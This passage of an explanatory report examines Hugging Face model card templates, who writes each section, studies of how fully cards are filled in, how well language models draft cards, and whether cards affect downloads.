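The merger removed some of the more demanding prompts. The 2018 format had places for intersectional results and for decision thresholds, the cut-off scores at which a model's output counts as a yes. The current template mentions neither. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, sorted 48 long cards for popular models into the 2018 headings. Only three had anything on decision thresholds, and four had intersectional results. Dropping the prompts therefore removed little that authors were writing, though some might have written more if the prompts had stayed.

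### Who writes which part

Hugging Face divides the work of writing a card among three roles, one of which has an invented name:

- The **developer**, who writes the code and runs the training, is needed for the training procedure, technical specifications and test results, and can help with limitations.
- The **sociotechnic**, who studies how technology and society interact over time, is needed for bias and risks and can help with out-of-scope uses. The examples are lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and rights advocates.
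- The **project organizer**, who understands the model's overall scope, is needed for the model details and uses, and answers questions about updates to the card.

One person can fill several roles. At the ferry lab, a single engineer would probably fill all three, and that engineer may know a lot about learning rates and little about discrimination. The user study found that people had the most trouble writing about uses, risks and limitations, and the sociotechnic is responsible for much of that work. Small teams are unlikely to have a sociotechnic, but the division of roles still shows them which parts of the card need outside advice.

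The template also defines the three terms in the heading of the hardest section. A bias is a stereotype, or a difference in performance that disadvantages some group. A risk is a social problem that the model might cause. A limitation is a likely failure that users can address by following the card's recommendations. Biases and risks generally depend on society as well as technology, while limitations are technical.

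For the ferry lab's classifier, a bias would be rating reviews in regional French as more negative than they are. A risk would be that the ferry company cuts the pay of crews with bad scores. Misreading sarcasm would be a limitation, and the matching recommendation might be to have a person check very short reviews. Hugging Face acknowledges that the categories can overlap, and here the misread regional French could lead to the pay cuts. The definition of a limitation is narrower than the ordinary one, because it doesn't clearly cover failures that nobody knows how to fix.

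### What Hugging Face added later

Not all of this wording dates from 2022. The BOINC AI website hosts what appears to be an older copy of the annotated template. That copy includes the three roles but lacks the definitions of bias, risk and limitation, as well as the field for the funder.

The instructions on evaluation also changed. Hugging Face still recommends disaggregated evaluation, in which authors report results separately by task, domain and population subgroup. This was Mitchell and colleagues' main request in 2018. The current version adds a sentence, not found in the older copy, saying that people most commonly use the section "to report aggregate evaluation performance on different task benchmarks".

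The revised template also describes misuse as using a model in a way "it will not work for". This leaves out harmful uses that a model works well for, such as secret surveillance with an accurate face detector. Card authors can still describe such uses, because the same prompt asks what users should not do.

The evaluation section includes an optional Societal Impact Assessment, which is also missing from the older copy. It covers whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for risks involving violence or non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face had added the assessment and revised its questions by about mid-2025. The original questions were about whether a model could produce a given kind of harmful content. According to the note to *Update model-card-annotated.md (#1418)*, most image generators capable of partial nudity can make some image that might qualify,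 but the danger depends on how easily they can make such images and how realistic the images are. The new questions are therefore about what the developers tested. They are easier to answer honestly, although a developer can answer "no" to the questions about testing and still complete the section.

Vaibhavs10 posted a shorter alternative, *Model Release Checklist*, at around the same time. This list of steps for publishing a model was last active in March 2025. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* is now a full guide, and the annotated template links to it at the top. It lists six things to include in a card: metadata, a description, usage examples, technical specifications, performance results, and limitations and biases. It doesn't mention out-of-scope uses, and carbon emissions are a separate, optional step. Much of the guide is about making a model easy to find and run. A card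 based only on the checklist will be useful, but closer to a product page than to the 2018 proposal.

### Drafts by language models

The checklist also includes an add-on that lets a coding agent upload the model and write its card. The best evidence so far on how well language models write model cards is a study Toma and colleagues published in August 2026. They started with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models on the Hub and kept only non-derivative models with long English cards, at most one per organisation, which left the 48 cards mentioned above.

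They first asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, to rearrange each existing card under the 2018 headings without adding anything. The median card kept 93.8% of its information, and only 1.9% of the subsections contained misplaced text. However, 10.2% of the subsections contained invented or misinterpreted material. These errors were most common in the subsections on ethical considerations and intended users, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In one case the model added broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not make, which is worse than leaving a blank because a reader may rely on them.

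Toma and colleagues then deleted the cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the other files in each repository and the model's research paper, if it had one. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing. A jury of language models checked the results and found 26 of the 48 cards (54%) entirely correct. The other 22 had between one and three incorrect subsections each. That makes about 31 errors in some 1,600 subsections, though many of the subsections were blank, so the share of cards with an error overstates how often the drafts were wrong.

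About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About another 23% were guesses, such as assuming from a model's name that it specialised in a language. Some of the sources also contradicted each other. BLOOM's configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens but its paper gives 250,680, so a card's author could easily have made the same mistake.

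The jury is the study's weak point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main jurors, so it was grading its own output, and the researchers did not check by hand whether the flagged errors were real.

The cards Gemini generated resembled the originals least in the sections on caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing datasets. The similarity score doesn't measure correctness, because a sensible caveat that differs from the original's also lowers it. But Gemini also left caveats and recommendations blank more often. Twelve of the generated cards had no caveats, compared with three of the originals.

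Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, and Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, so the error rate applies to an old model. A newer one would probably copy dataset sizes more reliably, but missing source material is a different problem. When Toma and colleagues withheld the research paper from the 26 models that had one, Gemini could not write recommendations for 20 of them. The ferry lab has no paper, and neither its configuration file nor its tokenizer records how the classifier handles sarcasm. An AI agent would have to run the test itself to draft that part of the card.

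## How fully are cards filled in, and do they affect use?

Fewer than half of the models on the Hub had a card on 1 October 2022, less than three months before Hugging Face released its guidebook. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports 32,111 cards among 74,970 model repositories. The paper puts the share at 44.2%, but its counts give 42.8%. The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

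Coverage has grown since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Popular models nearly always have a card. Toma and colleagues found cards for 993 of their top 1,000 models, but only 231 of the 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code.

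Dataset cards were less common. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the Hub in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a README, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any content. Those datasets received 95% of downloads.

The high download shares depend on a small number of repositories, with 82 datasets accounting for 80% of all dataset downloads. A famous dataset will almost certainly have a card, but people who need data on an unusual subject often won't find one.

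### What the cards contain

Liang and colleagues also measured fill rates, the share of cards in which a given section has content:

| Section | All 32,111 model cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without those 542, the section's fill rate would be about 0.3%. The fill rate for the training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the rate for the limitations section was falling by about 0.3 points, even after the researchers accounted for the type of model.

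Because there were so many cards to check, the researchers used a program to sort sections into topics by keyword. It removed tables, code, links and images from each README, then searched the section titles and remaining text for words associated with each topic. For example, a section that mentioned CO2 counted as environmental impact. The program assigned 89.51% of the sections to a topic.

Searching section names alone would not have worked because they vary so much. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in about 100 cards, including 97 for usage information.

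Because it relies on keywords, the program would miss a warning phrased in unexpected words, and it could count a section that mentions bias without describing any. The 15.4% for evaluation is probably too low, because the program discarded tables, where many authors put their scores, and because Liang and colleagues treat "Training Results" as a training heading. They also don't mention discarding the placeholder "More Information Needed", so a section containing only that text may have counted as filled.

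A manual check of 378 model cards, reported in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), found even less information. More than half of the cards had a heading for training data or intended use. But for metrics, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations, only 0.3% to 6.6% of the content matched the model card specification.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) assessed 132 documents, including 50 Hugging Face cards, on 22 yes-or-no questions. Of all the documents, 32% named situations in which people should not use the model. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had reduced an ethical problem, or gave measurements of one. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards, so displaying a README as a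 "model card" had apparently not changed what people wrote.

Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. Of the Hugging Face cards, 44% simply described the model as an implementation of a research paper and linked to it. Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow such links, because the 2018 proposal was for a compact document that users could read without searching through papers.

### Cards measured against the 2022 template

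Liang and colleagues collected their cards before the 2022 template existed, so their fill rates can't show whether the template helped. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It covers the 500 most downloaded models on the Hub in August 2024 for three-way sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, much as the invented ferry lab's classifier sorts reviews. Four people compared each card with the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template and marked the information as full, partial or absent.

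| Template element | Models with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training settings | 59% |

Cards may not have deteriorated since 2022, even though these figures look worse than that year's fill rates. The sample covers a single task and includes many obscure models, with the top 100 receiving more than 99.99% of the downloads. The figures also don't isolate the template's effect, since some cards may be older than the template and others may have started as automatic drafts. To measure that effect, a study would need to compare cards for similar models, some started from the template and some not.

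Some gaps made models hard to use. For 23% of the models, users could not find out what the output labels meant. Someone who entered a ferry review and got back "Label1" would not know whether the review was positive.

Kadasi and colleagues also retested the models on three standard datasets from similar fields, because almost no card specified its evaluation data. Of the models with a reported score, 88% did worse on these datasets. The researchers conclude that these models' authors overstated performance, but the result doesn't establish this, because a model can do worse on unfamiliar text without its author having exaggerated. The missing details about evaluation data are the clearer failing, since nobody can repeat the original test without them.

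In a more recent audit of 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues found much higher rates. Over 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope use. However, these rates include cards that only mention a topic, and Mamirov and colleagues often found the treatment of safety and bias superficial. They also selected cards from a wide range of models, while Kadasi and colleagues' sample came from one crowded category.

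Even cards that researchers have praised cover some topics better than others. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) studied five such cards and five for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the data, training process or results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, as did two of the cards for trending models. The cards mostly omitted fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

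Card authors may be concentrating on what their users ask about. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Of these, 121 were about running or deploying a model and 72 were about documentation or example code, but only four were about bias or content moderation. People affected by a model's decisions are unlikely to post in these threads, so the counts are poor evidence of what those people need to know.

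Dataset cards also consist mostly of practical information. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 36.2% of the text described the dataset and 33.6% its structure. Only 2.1% covered considerations for using the data, such as biases and limitations. Yet 86 of these 100 cards had content in all five main sections of the template, so a section can count as complete while containing very little.

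A third of non-empty dataset cards (33.2%) also had a usage section, with information such as how to download the data, although the template didn't include one. This suggests that card authors thought users needed something the template left out. Even so, when five people rated 150 of the cards, usage guidance got the lowest score, 1.14 out of 5. Yang and colleagues recommend adding a usage section to the template.

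### Shorter cards for derivative models

Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card was, on average, about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters. Cards with this wording began as automatic drafts, but their authors may have edited them since.

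A derivative model's card can be short and still adequate if readers can rely on the original model's card, which they can reach through the base_model link. Warnings copied into hundreds of derivative cards would also be harder to correct. Short cards work best for quantized models, which keep the original's training data and intended uses. Their cards mainly have to describe the compression and any loss of quality.

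A parent model's card is less complete as a description of a model fine-tuned from it. The CamemBERT card, for example, can't include test results for the ferry lab's classifier. Laufer and colleagues found that when one model was made from another, the listed task changed in 23% of cases and the licence in about 15%. Derivative models also tended to list fewer languages.

Toma and colleagues note that not all cards clearly specify their base model. When they do, the chain of cards can be long. One family descended from an IBM language model has 147 members across five generations, so a reader starting from the last generation might have to open four more cards, any of which could be nearly empty. Google's Gemini cards also refer readers back through the cards for earlier versions.

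The base_model field is part of the card, so a derivative model with no card normally has no link to its parent. Laufer and colleagues could compare card lengths only where both models had cards. They may therefore have underestimated how much documentation is lost from one generation to the next.

### Do fuller cards bring more users?

Popular models have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 of the 2.67 million public models on the Hub in February 2026. Each was at least about six months old, had at least two likes and took up at least 300 MiB of storage. The median card had 451 words among the top 10% by monthly downloads and 234 among the bottom 80%. Ranking the models by likes instead gave medians of 483 and 240.

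The two groups still overlap a great deal. Wu and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random popular model has a longer card than a random model from the other group, minus the probability that it has a shorter one. For downloads, delta was 0.296, which counts as a small effect. At that value, the popular model would have the longer card in about 65% of random pairs.

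This is only an association, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A well-known company may attract downloads through its reputation and also have staff to write long cards, and the researchers did not control for reputation. Authors may also improve a card because many people have started using the model. Word count is a crude measure of quality too, and the study did not measure whether a card had a limitations section.

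Kadasi and colleagues measured completeness instead of length and found a similar pattern. Among the sentiment models they studied, completeness was much more strongly correlated with download rank (0.619) than with performance (at most 0.231).

Yang and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of a usage section on dataset downloads. They trained a language model to predict downloads from a card's text. When they removed the usage section from cards that had one, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. But the model's predictions were based on correlations between card text and downloads, so the drop doesn't show that real users would have behaved differently.

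Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2022 to separate the effect of a card from the popularity of its model. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all created in 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and 16 in the week of 14 November, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The control group was 92 randomly selected models that met the same conditions and received no new cards.

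Downloads can change for reasons that have nothing to do with cards, so the team used a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with new cards. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that every model started at about 1 and the largest ones did not dominate. They then fitted this equation:

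Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's adjusted downloads. T is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. Y changes by β₂ in the control group and by β₂ + β₃ in the group with new cards, so β₃ is the estimated effect of the cards. If adjusted downloads rose by 2% for controls and 10% for models with new cards, β₃ would be 0.08, or eight percentage points.

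The two batches gave very different results (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Batch | Models with new cards | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| First (26 models) | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second (16 models) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, the estimated effect was essentially zero. In the second, the models with new cards gained significantly more downloads than the controls (p = 0.01). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models then.

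The dates don't support that explanation. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, which was within both the three weeks after the first upload week (14 November to 4 December) and the three weeks after the second (21 November to 11 December). The controls were measured over the same holiday, and their downloads rose slightly in the first batch.

Chance is a more likely reason for the disagreement, and Liang and colleagues also mention their small sample. The second batch had only 16 models, so one or two that became popular for other reasons could have raised the average considerably. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, and roughly nine-tenths of it came from the second batch. Liang and colleagues call the overall effect moderate, but the experiment doesn't establish that new cards reliably increase downloads. They recommend larger randomized studies.

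Downloads are also an imperfect measure of how useful a card is. They include automatic requests from software, made without anyone reading the card, and a new card may attract users through its metadata rather than its text. A useful warning could reduce downloads if some readers choose a more suitable model because of it.
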